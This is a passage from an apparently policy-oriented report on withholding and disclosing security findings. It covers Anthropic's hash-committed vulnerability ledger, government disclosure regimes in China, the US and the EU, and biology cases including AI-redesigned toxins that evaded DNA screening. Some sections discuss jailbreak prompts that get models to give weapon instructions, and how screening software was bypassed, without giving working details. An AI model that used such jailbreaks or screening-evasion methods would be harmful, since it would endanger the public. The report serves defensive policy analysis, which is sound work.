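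Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws within weeks, and over 99% of everything it had found was still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic first required these partners to keep their findings inside the program, then revised the terms in May to let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public.

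Carlini and colleagues described several of the unpatched flaws only in general terms. For one flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, they gave the type of error and its effect but not the product. They acknowledged that such claims are hard to verify, so they published a cryptographic hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each withheld document and promised to release the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

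Anthropic later extended this to a public ledger. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. The ledger held 7,349 hashes and reveals more about each flaw in stages:

- Before Anthropic reports the flaw, the public sees the hash and its date.
- After the report, the public also sees the severity, the status and the date of discovery.
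- When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds the product, the kind of flaw and its identifier.

Project Zero's early notices name the product but leave out the severity. They are more useful to defenders than Anthropic's format, because a company cannot prepare for a critical flaw without knowing which program it affects. Anthropic's format reveals less to attackers and lets outsiders count the serious flaws whose details are still withheld.

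About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the deadline, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay weakened the deadline, but publishing on time would have exposed the software's users. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they were receiving more reports than before.

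Garrity also found the policy unclear. In one place Anthropic promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. The revised text in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has new numbers but the same ambiguity. A public body would need to state separately when it will announce a flaw and when it will publish the exploit.

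### What a hash commitment proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string or to find a different file with the same string. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a string beginning with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning with 185f8db3.

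Suppose a clearinghouse finishes its report on the parcel carrier on March 10 and publishes only the report's hash. In September, when a fix for the server is available, the clearinghouse publishes the report itself. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one from March. If the two match, the report existed in March and nobody has changed a character since. If an official had meanwhile deleted a sentence about a warning that Company A ignored, the hashes would differ.

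But if the official had left the warning out before March 10, the hashes would still match. A commitment does not prove that a document is complete or true, and Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that their withheld files "could be empty". A dishonest publisher could also commit to two versions of a report and later reveal the more convenient one. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash from its ledger. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, if the company withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the entry shows only the hash and the commitment date, so outsiders cannot check whether the withdrawal was justified.

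A hash can reveal the contents of a short document. If the clearinghouse hashed only the name of the vulnerable product, an attacker could hash a list of a thousand products and look for the match. Adding a long random string to the name before hashing prevents this. The clearinghouse should also hash each field of the record separately, because with a single hash for the whole report, readers could not check the published parts until every passage was public.

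Adding hashes of the withheld material to the reports on the Hugging Face breach would have taken little effort and would have shown whether anyone later changed that material. Determining whether the material mattered still required outside investigators.

### Weaknesses that have no fix

Much of a typical AI incident fits this process. In the invented record, the maker can repair the permission check and the carrier can restrict its agent's network access. A jailbreak of a model that runs on a company's own servers fits less well. The company may block the prompt within hours, but a reworded version may work the next day, and the same prompt may also jailbreak competitors' models. When a software flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic's rule is to try to inform and support every maintainer before publishing. Anthropic's older proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, would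 have AI developers tell each other about risks and remedies in a similar way.

The process fails for a freely downloadable model. Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes one produce weapon instructions. Nobody can recall the copies, so if the clearinghouse has to wait for a fix, it will never publish the details. If it publishes them on a fixed date instead, it will release a working method against a model that is still as vulnerable.

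Google Project Zero publishes unfixed software flaws, but its reasons do not apply to a jailbreak prompt for a model whose existing copies cannot be patched. Project Zero argues that few flaws remain unfixed at the deadline, that attackers need substantial extra work to turn a typical report into an attack, and that a patch usually arrives soon afterwards. A jailbreak prompt may work as soon as someone pastes it in. When a software maker refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and marks it "WontFix", which encourages makers to assess reports carefully. The same pressure might make an AI developer more careful with its next model, but it would not protect anyone from the current one.

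AI incident repositories also have to treat severity differently. CERT/CC says it will probably publish sooner when a threat is especially serious, and Anthropic's new policy allows less time for severe flaws than for others. Publishing sooner makes sense when publicity speeds up a fix or helps users protect themselves. When there is no fix, greater severity is usually a reason to keep the details secret for longer.

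Keeping the prompt secret does not remove the weakness. Other people can find the same prompt, with or without the help of an AI model, and companies that offer the downloadable model to customers cannot filter out requests that use a method they don't know about. A clearinghouse could follow the advice in the section "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix" of CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by giving the prompt privately to those companies. It could also immediately tell the public that the model has a weakness of this general kind, much as Project Zero announces a flaw without describing it.

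The public notice would need a review date instead of a publication date. Every six months, for example, reviewers could check whether the prompt has appeared elsewhere and whether it still gives any uplift beyond what newer models and ordinary sources provide. If it gives none, the clearinghouse can publish it. The reviewers should not work for an agency that might want to use the weakness, since some governments keep software flaws secret for their own hacking.

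## Governments that delay or keep vulnerability reports

A government that both defends computers and breaks into them has two reasons to keep a software flaw secret. Its defenders want to give the maker time to write a fix, while its intelligence services may want to exploit the flaw until it is fixed. The two kinds of delay look the same to outsiders. China, the United States and the EU have each written rules on who may withhold information about flaws. The clearest evidence of an intelligence service interfering with publication comes from China.

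### China's two-day rule

Since September 1, 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rule also restricts what researchers may publish, as Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, explain:

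- Researchers must wait until the maker has dealt with a flaw. If they think the public needs an earlier warning, they assess the flaw with the maker and report it to the ministries of industry and public security, which then control publication.
- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.
- They may not release tools for exploiting flaws, and when they publish a flaw they must also publish a remedy or a way to prevent attacks.
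- During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish flaws.

Parts of this rule, such as the limits on releasing exploit code, are good practice. But a researcher in China cannot set a deadline for publishing the way Project Zero does. If the maker never fixes the flaw, the ministries decide whether to publish it. Duan and Xie list no date by which the ministries must decide.

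In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not reporting to it a severe flaw the company had found in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Alibaba had told only the program's developers. Because Log4j was not Alibaba's product, Cary and Del Rosso conclude in *Sleight of hand* (2023) that the reporting duty seems to extend to flaws that researchers find in other companies' code.

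### The recipients of Chinese reports

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The industry ministry has to share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national incident response team. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database whose partners receive its data so that they can protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso link to the hack of Anthem, a US health insurer.

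These findings show that organizations with hackers can get the reports, but not that they used a particular one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further, stating that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and thought the new rule was the likely cause, although Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

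They also found signs that reports of some flaws were not reaching the companies that could fix them. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, published a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had passed its reports to the makers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once the makers released patches. One foreign company told the authors that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but getting no reports about its products in return. This is only one company's account, and the database figures are indirect evidence, but if the authors are right, keeping the flaws secret did not give the makers time to fix them.

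The rule may still help China's defenders. If security companies can read all the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can write detection rules before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso nevertheless advise the United States against copying the system, partly because a central store of flaws and intrusions would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

The intelligence ministry also receives vulnerability reports directly from security companies. It runs a separate public database, the CNNVD, and 151 security companies had joined its support program by 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Adding up such requirements, Cary and Del Rosso estimate that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, assuming the companies submit as many as they are required to.

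### Altered dates in the intelligence ministry's database

Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* compared the CNNVD with the US National Vulnerability Database in November 2017. The Chinese database was usually faster, listing a flaw an average of 13 days after it became public, compared with 33 days for the US database.

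Of 17,940 flaws, the security company then examined the 268 exceptions that the US database had listed within about six days but the CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list. High-severity flaws made up 43% of this group but only about a third of all flaws. In three batches of flaws that makers had announced together, the CNNVD listed the least severe flaws first and the others between three weeks and several months later.

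Two delays looked especially suspicious. The CNNVD took 57 days to list a flaw in Microsoft Office while a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it against financial analysts. The longest delay, 236 days, concerned phone software from a Shanghai company that secretly sent users' text messages and call logs to a server in China. The CNNVD's entries for both flaws contained less detail than the US ones, so extra analysis does not explain the delays.

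Recorded Future also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese hacking groups, and the US database listed 31 of them before the CNNVD. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the US database listed 31 of the flaws within a day of disclosure, which left the CNNVD little chance to list them first, and the CNNVD listed 30 within six days. In a comparison group of 13 flaws linked to NSA hacking tools, the US database was first for 11. With samples this small, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

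The best evidence came in February 2018, when Recorded Future checked the dates again. According to its report *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, the CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 slow entries by an average of 57 days, so that the delays disappeared. It had also backdated 72 of 75 slow entries that were not in the original study. Recorded Future found no changes in the ordinary entries it checked.

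Somebody therefore identified the delayed entries and hid the delays. Recorded Future's explanation is that the ministry was checking which flaws its hackers could use. A database manager embarrassed by slow work might also have hidden the delays, but Recorded Future's explanation is more likely because slow work would not explain why entries for more severe flaws were delayed longer. The changes do not prove why each delay happened.

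The false dates could also hurt victims. Suppose attackers had used the Office flaw on May 15, 2017, against a company that relied on the CNNVD. The company could not have read about the flaw there before June 7, but the altered entry gives April 13, so an investigator might blame the company for ignoring a warning. Recorded Future could show the change because it had kept screenshots. If the CNNVD had published a hash of each entry on the day it appeared, anyone could have detected the change.

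### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a zero-day or keep it for hacking. The government created it in 2010 and acknowledged it only in 2014, while denying press reports that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

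1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the Justice Department, as well as agencies with more defensive or civilian roles, such as Homeland Security, Energy and State.
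4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting it.

Under the government's 2017 charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to discover the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and the effect on US companies and foreign relations if it came out that the government knew about the flaw. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

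These criteria are sensible, but the people applying them have a stake in the result. The NSA, one of the government's main hacking agencies, also serves as the secretariat. Nobody on the board represents the public or the software makers. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public cannot tell how often "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones. Having a written procedure also did not guarantee that agencies followed it. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that until 2013 the NSA was the only agency reviewing its flaws, and did so internally.

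Congress requires the government to publish figures on the flaws it discloses, but the government had released only one year of figures when Zero Day wrote about them. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws it had kept in earlier years. The appendix was supposed to include how many of the 39 had since been patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that number. It also omits how many flaws the government kept.

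Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The government disclosed 29 newly submitted flaws in 2023, so at that rate it would have reviewed about 32 and kept three. But it also released ten older flaws that year, more than it would keep in three years at that rate. Unless earlier years had many more submissions, the government either released much of its stock in 2023 or keeps a larger share than the 90% figure suggests. That figure also excludes flaws that never go through review, such as those that agencies buy under a nondisclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government on similar terms.

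A government that keeps a flaw secret also risks having its exploit stolen. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before it warned the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to disable hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

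### Estimates of rediscovery

The case for keeping a flaw depends on how soon someone else will find it. Two studies from 2017 give very different rates.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organization, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that supplied them for use. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. The flaws remained undisclosed for an average of 6.9 years.

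In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws reported to the makers of software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They counted how often two people had independently reported the same flaw, and estimated that this happens to 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. RAND's suppliers looked for flaws that would stay useful, so they probably favored obscure ones. People who report flaws for a reward often search the same popular programs with similar tools, so they find the same flaws more often. RAND also could not count rediscoveries by anyone who kept quiet, such as another government, so its rate is a minimum. Herr and colleagues missed these rediscoveries too, and there was less time for someone else to report a flaw in their data because the maker would usually fix it.

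If others rediscover a fraction *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. This assumes a constant rate, but others probably find the easiest flaws first.

| Yearly rediscovery | Secret after one year | Secret after five years | Time until others know half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | About 12 years |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 85% | 44% | About 4 years |
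| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 80% | 33% | About 3 years |

At RAND's rate, a government that keeps a flaw for a year is fairly unlikely to expose the public to another attacker who knows about it. At 20%, someone else would find one flaw in five before the board's next yearly review. To keep the chance of someone else finding a flaw between reviews below 5%, the board would have to meet about every ten months at RAND's rate and every eleven weeks at 20%.

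Both studies predate the AI models that, according to Anthropic and Project Zero, have made rediscovery more likely. If the rediscovery rate has reached 50% a year, a hypothetical figure, the same 5% limit would require a review every four weeks. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming wave of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process for retaining them.

RAND's estimate is probably the better guide to a government's stock of carefully chosen exploits, at least before AI. A clearinghouse for AI incidents would receive a different mix of reports. Many people try to jailbreak the same few popular models, much as many people searched for flaws in the software that Herr and colleagues studied, so a clearinghouse should expect others to find a secret jailbreak fairly soon.

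### Delays under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

From September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A maker has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a general description within 72 hours. It must then send a final report, with details of the flaw and the fix, within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

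The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards them without delay to its counterparts in other countries where the maker sells the product. In exceptional circumstances it may delay forwarding them on "justified cybersecurity-related grounds", for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way, but only for as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying a report and when it expects to forward it.

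A stricter form of secrecy keeps most of the report from ENISA as well. It applies if the maker indicates that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one country, that sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing it would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, what general kind of product and exploit it concerns, and that someone raised security grounds. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend, but not order, that the national team share the report.

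The "essential interests" ground is the most open to abuse because it could cover a national intelligence operation. The maker has to invoke it, so the national team can't use it alone, but a government could pressure a company into invoking it.

More than 50 security experts had objected to an earlier draft in an open letter of October 2023. They feared that governments would use the reports for spying, that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, and that researchers would become reluctant to report flaws. They asked the EU to drop the duty, or else to ban governments from using the reports for intelligence or attack, require a report only after a fix is available, and exempt flaws that only good-faith researchers had exploited.

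EU lawmakers adopted the exemption for researchers by limiting the duty to flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited. They kept the 24-hour deadline but largely met the concern about timing, because the early reports need only general information and the detailed one comes after a remedy. A government gains less from a report on a flaw that attackers already use than from the reports China collects, which also cover unexploited flaws. But the act does not include the ban on offensive use, so it does not expressly prevent the national team from giving an intelligence service a working exploit that a maker volunteers in its first report.

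### Tests for a protective delay

| | China's 2021 rule | US equities process | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker know about the flaw? | Yes, if it filed the report | No, while the government keeps the flaw | Yes |
| Limit on the delay | None if the maker never fixes the flaw | Yearly review, but no end date | As long as strictly necessary, with an expected date |
| Reasons in writing | None required | Classified | Sent to ENISA |
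| Outside check | None | Congressional intelligence committees | ENISA, which can only recommend |

A delay can protect users only if someone is working on a fix or another defense in the meantime. A clearinghouse should therefore tell whoever can repair a flaw as soon as it receives the report, whether or not it tells the public. When the US review board keeps a flaw secret, it deliberately withholds it from the people who could repair it. That decision may still be right, for instance if the flaw gives access to a terrorist group's phones, but the benefit comes from spying, not from protecting the product's users.

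The delay also needs a time limit, or regular reviews if the flaw may never have a fix. Based on the rediscovery estimates, reviews for a jailbreak of a downloadable model should probably be months apart rather than years. An official who wants to extend the delay should have to write a new justification.

Requiring officials to write down their reasons for a delay makes a self-serving one harder to hide. If an intelligence service wanted another month to exploit the file server in the invented parcel carrier record, an official would have to write that down or make up another reason. "National security" should not be enough, because it could mean either protecting people from the flaw or exploiting it. The official could instead state in the notice, for example, that the maker is still testing a fix, which the maker can confirm or deny.

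Someone with no role in offensive hacking has to review the grounds for a delay, with access to the full report and the power to end the delay. ENISA does not conduct hacking operations, but it may see only an outline of the report and can only make recommendations. The congressional committees receive numbers after the fact. A reviewer who can see everything but answers to the intelligence service would not solve the problem either.

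The experts' proposed ban on offensive use would remove much of the temptation, though outsiders would struggle to check compliance. The ban would matter for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July 2026. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists Gold Eagle's members, who include the defense secretary and the director of the NSA, which also helped write the October guidance on AI incidents. Both officials bring technical skill, but the organizations they lead also carry out hacking. At the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had published no guidance on which confidentiality protections apply to the flaws companies submit. Until such guidance bans offensive use, a company must decide whether to submit an unpatched flaw without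 knowing whether the government might use it.

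## Biology findings published without their methods

Software researchers can often keep a flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it, but biologists who learn how to make a virus more dangerous have no maker to tell, and a vaccine or treatment may take years. They can publish the finding without the methods, but then other scientists cannot repeat or check the work. Scientists and their advisers tried this with two bird flu papers in 2011, a botulinum toxin in 2013 and a study of AI-redesigned toxins in 2025, with very different results.

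### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed nearly 60% of those with a confirmed infection. It had not caused a pandemic because it hardly ever spread between people. That year, two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each created a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health agencies should look for in wild viruses. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

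The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals did not have to follow this advice.

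Board members gave their reasons in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and colleagues, 2012). They could not estimate how likely misuse was, but they considered the possible harm so great that caution should come first. As a hypothetical example, if a release would kill 10 million people and publishing the methods raised its probability by one in 100,000, publication would add 100 expected deaths and would have to save more than 100 lives to make up for them. But this reasoning could justify hiding almost any research on pandemic viruses, since nobody can show that a risk is smaller than one in 100,000 or how many lives the methods would save.

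The board asked the government to find a way to give the details it wanted cut to responsible scientists and health officials. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, made agreement to the cuts conditional on such a system. The government said it was working on one, but the system never opened.

One reason was that nobody had settled who would qualify to receive the details. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, many of them flu experts, to Geneva. They concluded that no one could quickly decide who should hold the details, who should receive them and on what terms, so they preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. Access was also a political question, because countries where H5N1 circulated had supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories, and a WHO agreement of May 2011 entitled them to share in the benefits. An American list of approved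 readers would have required their scientists to get permission to read about viruses that their own countries had provided.

Export law was another obstacle. US rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, but generally not details they share in confidence. Removing the methods from a paper could therefore make them controlled information, and an approved scientist abroad might need a license to receive them. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before he sent the revised manuscript to *Science*, and granted it only in late April.

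Freedom-of-information law might also have been an obstacle. Nine months before the board's recommendation, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Milner* that agencies could not withhold unclassified records merely because releasing them would be dangerous. A federal agency that kept the full manuscripts for approved readers would have needed an exemption that covered them. Some of the information had already spread, because the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

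In late March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification. The majority gave three main reasons. The revised papers did not seem to give a reader the immediate means to cause harm. New evidence suggested that knowing the specific genetic changes could help health agencies monitor wild viruses. The majority also argued that countries would cooperate against pandemics only if scientists shared information freely. Since no restricted-access system existed, the members were in effect choosing between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

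Michael Osterholm, a board member from the University of Minnesota, did not accept the reversal. He complained to NIH that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to favor publication. His objection deserves some weight because the government had both convened the meeting and paid for the research.

Secrecy had meanwhile distorted the public debate. For about three months, people argued over how dangerous Fouchier's virus was without being able to check the manuscript. Some relied on early reports, which gave the impression that ferrets had died after catching the virus through the air. At the end of February, Fouchier said publicly that they had not.

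*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, roughly four and six months after the board's first recommendation.

### The botulinum "type H" sequence

Botulinum toxin paralyzes muscles and can stop a person from breathing. Doctors treat patients with antitoxins, which are antibodies that bind to particular types of the toxin and neutralize them. Scientists recognized seven types, A to G, until October 2013, when Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, "type H", in bacteria from a baby with botulism. In their tests, the antitoxins for the known types did not protect against it.

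Barash, Arnon and their colleagues described the discovery in two papers in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence. They had consulted several US government agencies, and the journal's editors agreed to the omission. The researchers planned to release the sequence once an effective treatment existed.

In principle, this was better than most secrecy rules because it specified an event that would end the secrecy. But that event depended on the researchers' own finding that no treatment worked. Other scientists could not test that finding without the sequence or the bacterium, so the secrecy would also hide any error in it.

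It was wrong. The California laboratory eventually supplied the bacterium to others, and by December 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had published a draft of its genome. In June 2015, Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that existing type A antitoxin, including that in the combined products doctors already used, neutralized the toxin completely. The toxin is a hybrid with parts resembling two known types, A and F, and many scientists now classify it that way instead of as a type of its own.

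The sequence stayed secret for about 14 months, and the published correction took 20. Some of that delay had other causes. US law tightly restricts who may possess or ship botulinum-producing bacteria, and CDC would have needed months for its experiments in any case. But a specialist with the sequence could have compared it with the known toxins in a day, and its resemblance to type A would have been an obvious reason to retest type A antitoxin. Secrecy probably delayed that first doubt by up to a year and the laboratory proof by somewhat less.

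The authors could have avoided most of these drawbacks without telling the public anything more. CDC works with dangerous toxins and helps supply antitoxin to US hospitals, so it could have repeated the antitoxin test before the papers came out. An AI incident clearinghouse may face the same problem when a developer reports that a model gave a user real help toward a weapon and asks to keep the whole exchange secret. The developer may misjudge how much the answer would help. Two or three independent experts should read the full exchange early, because nobody else will be able to notice such a mistake.

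### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening

The third case began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop and wanted to know whether AI could rewrite a toxin so that DNA screening software no longer recognized it. Companies that sell custom DNA to biologists, such as Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, use this software to check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. Horvitz's colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available protein design tools to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, neither company's software detected the variants.

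Horvitz showed the result to a few trusted contacts, including government officials. One of them, Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's biosecurity lead, advised against distributing it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team decided to treat the problem like a software zero-day and keep it confidential until the screening companies had a fix.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the main test, which covered many more proteins. The team chose 72 proteins of concern, 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, and used three open-source models to generate 76,080 redesigned sequences. It then sent these to four developers of screening software, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). A redesigned sequence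 may not produce a working protein, so the team also used software to predict each protein's shape. It considered a variant more likely to work if its predicted shape was close to the original's, and gave more weight to whether the screening software caught those variants.

Before the fix, the software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool caught only about 23% of them, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). Most of the developers then updated their software, which raised average detection to 72%. Other accounts report that only about 3% were missed, but that figure covers only the variants judged most likely to work, while the 72% includes many that probably would not. Ticong gives no average for the original software, so comparing 23% with 72% does not show how much average detection improved.

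The danger was also partly hypothetical. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist and chair of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA companies, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools tested might not be good enough to keep a protein working while evading the updated software.

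### Two years from discovery to publication

Fixing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two, and that the team wrote a paper within a month and expanded it within two months. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what the paper should contain and how to release it.

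The team kept the work confidential for ten months while it tested and improved the fixes. Around July 2024, it described the weakness to the members of Diggans's consortium, which has more than 40 companies and organizations in ten countries, and told them where to get the updated software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues released a first public version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024, and *Science* published the final paper on October 2, 2025.

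During the confidential phase, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening tools, and the rest of the team agreed that they could tell anyone who already had the skill and equipment to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Beal told Microsoft that it made no sense to keep the details from people who already had this ability. Such people gain almost nothing from being told. But the rule is based only on ability, so a clearinghouse would also have to ask whether the person needs the details.

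The team consulted governments and biosecurity groups about publication. Some experts wanted every detail published so that others could build defenses, while some wanted almost nothing published. The first manuscript sent to *Science* left out sensitive details and explained why. According to The Tech, the journal rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since reviewers wanted other scientists to be able to repeat the work and the team was trying to keep criminals from doing so.

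The researchers decided what to publish by asking how much each piece of information would add to what a malicious reader could already do with the open-source tools. This test of uplift allowed them to publish more. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said the *Science* paper restored much of the information missing from the 2024 version. By January 2025, people in the field were already telling Alexanian that the 2024 version, even with those omissions, persuaded them more than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data.

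### How the restricted material can be obtained

The team gave the remaining material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit where Alexanian is a technical lead. Alexanian described three kinds of restricted material to Microsoft Research:

| Material | How it might help someone cause harm |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | It would save the work of generating them |
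| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | It would also show where the software failed |
| The computer code for the study | It would provide the whole process ready to use |

Researchers apply to IBBIS by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, and successful applicants sign an agreement that bars them from disclosing what they receive. Alexanian expects that most people with a recognizable institution and a reason for asking will qualify, and someone without an institution can explain why they have none. Refused applicants receive a list of reasons and can respond to them. California's law on AI incident reports gives requesters less, because it lets officials refuse a request for any report without considering who is asking.

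The material can become public when the risks subside, but Microsoft gives no date and doesn't say how low the risks must be. A review every year or two would be easy to add. It could start with the team's own test, since the sequences would hardly need protection once anyone could generate better ones with ordinary tools. Diggans noted in 2025 that the tools in the study were already two years old.

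Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, along with a plan for passing the material to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes. A restricted archive is useless to science once nobody answers requests for access. Few government incident databases have guaranteed funding for even five years, so a clearinghouse that withholds material would need a similar plan for transferring it to a successor.

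Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appears to have published figures on the system's use, such as how many people have applied, how many the committee has approved, or how long applicants waited. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the system gives scientists access in practice or mainly made it possible to publish the paper. Publishing the number of applications and approvals each year, along with the reasons for refusals, would not help an attacker.

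The original team made the best-documented later use of the data. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the updated software under harder conditions. They found it effective against widely used design tools but expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. They again withheld the supplementary data as a possible information hazard and directed readers to IBBIS.

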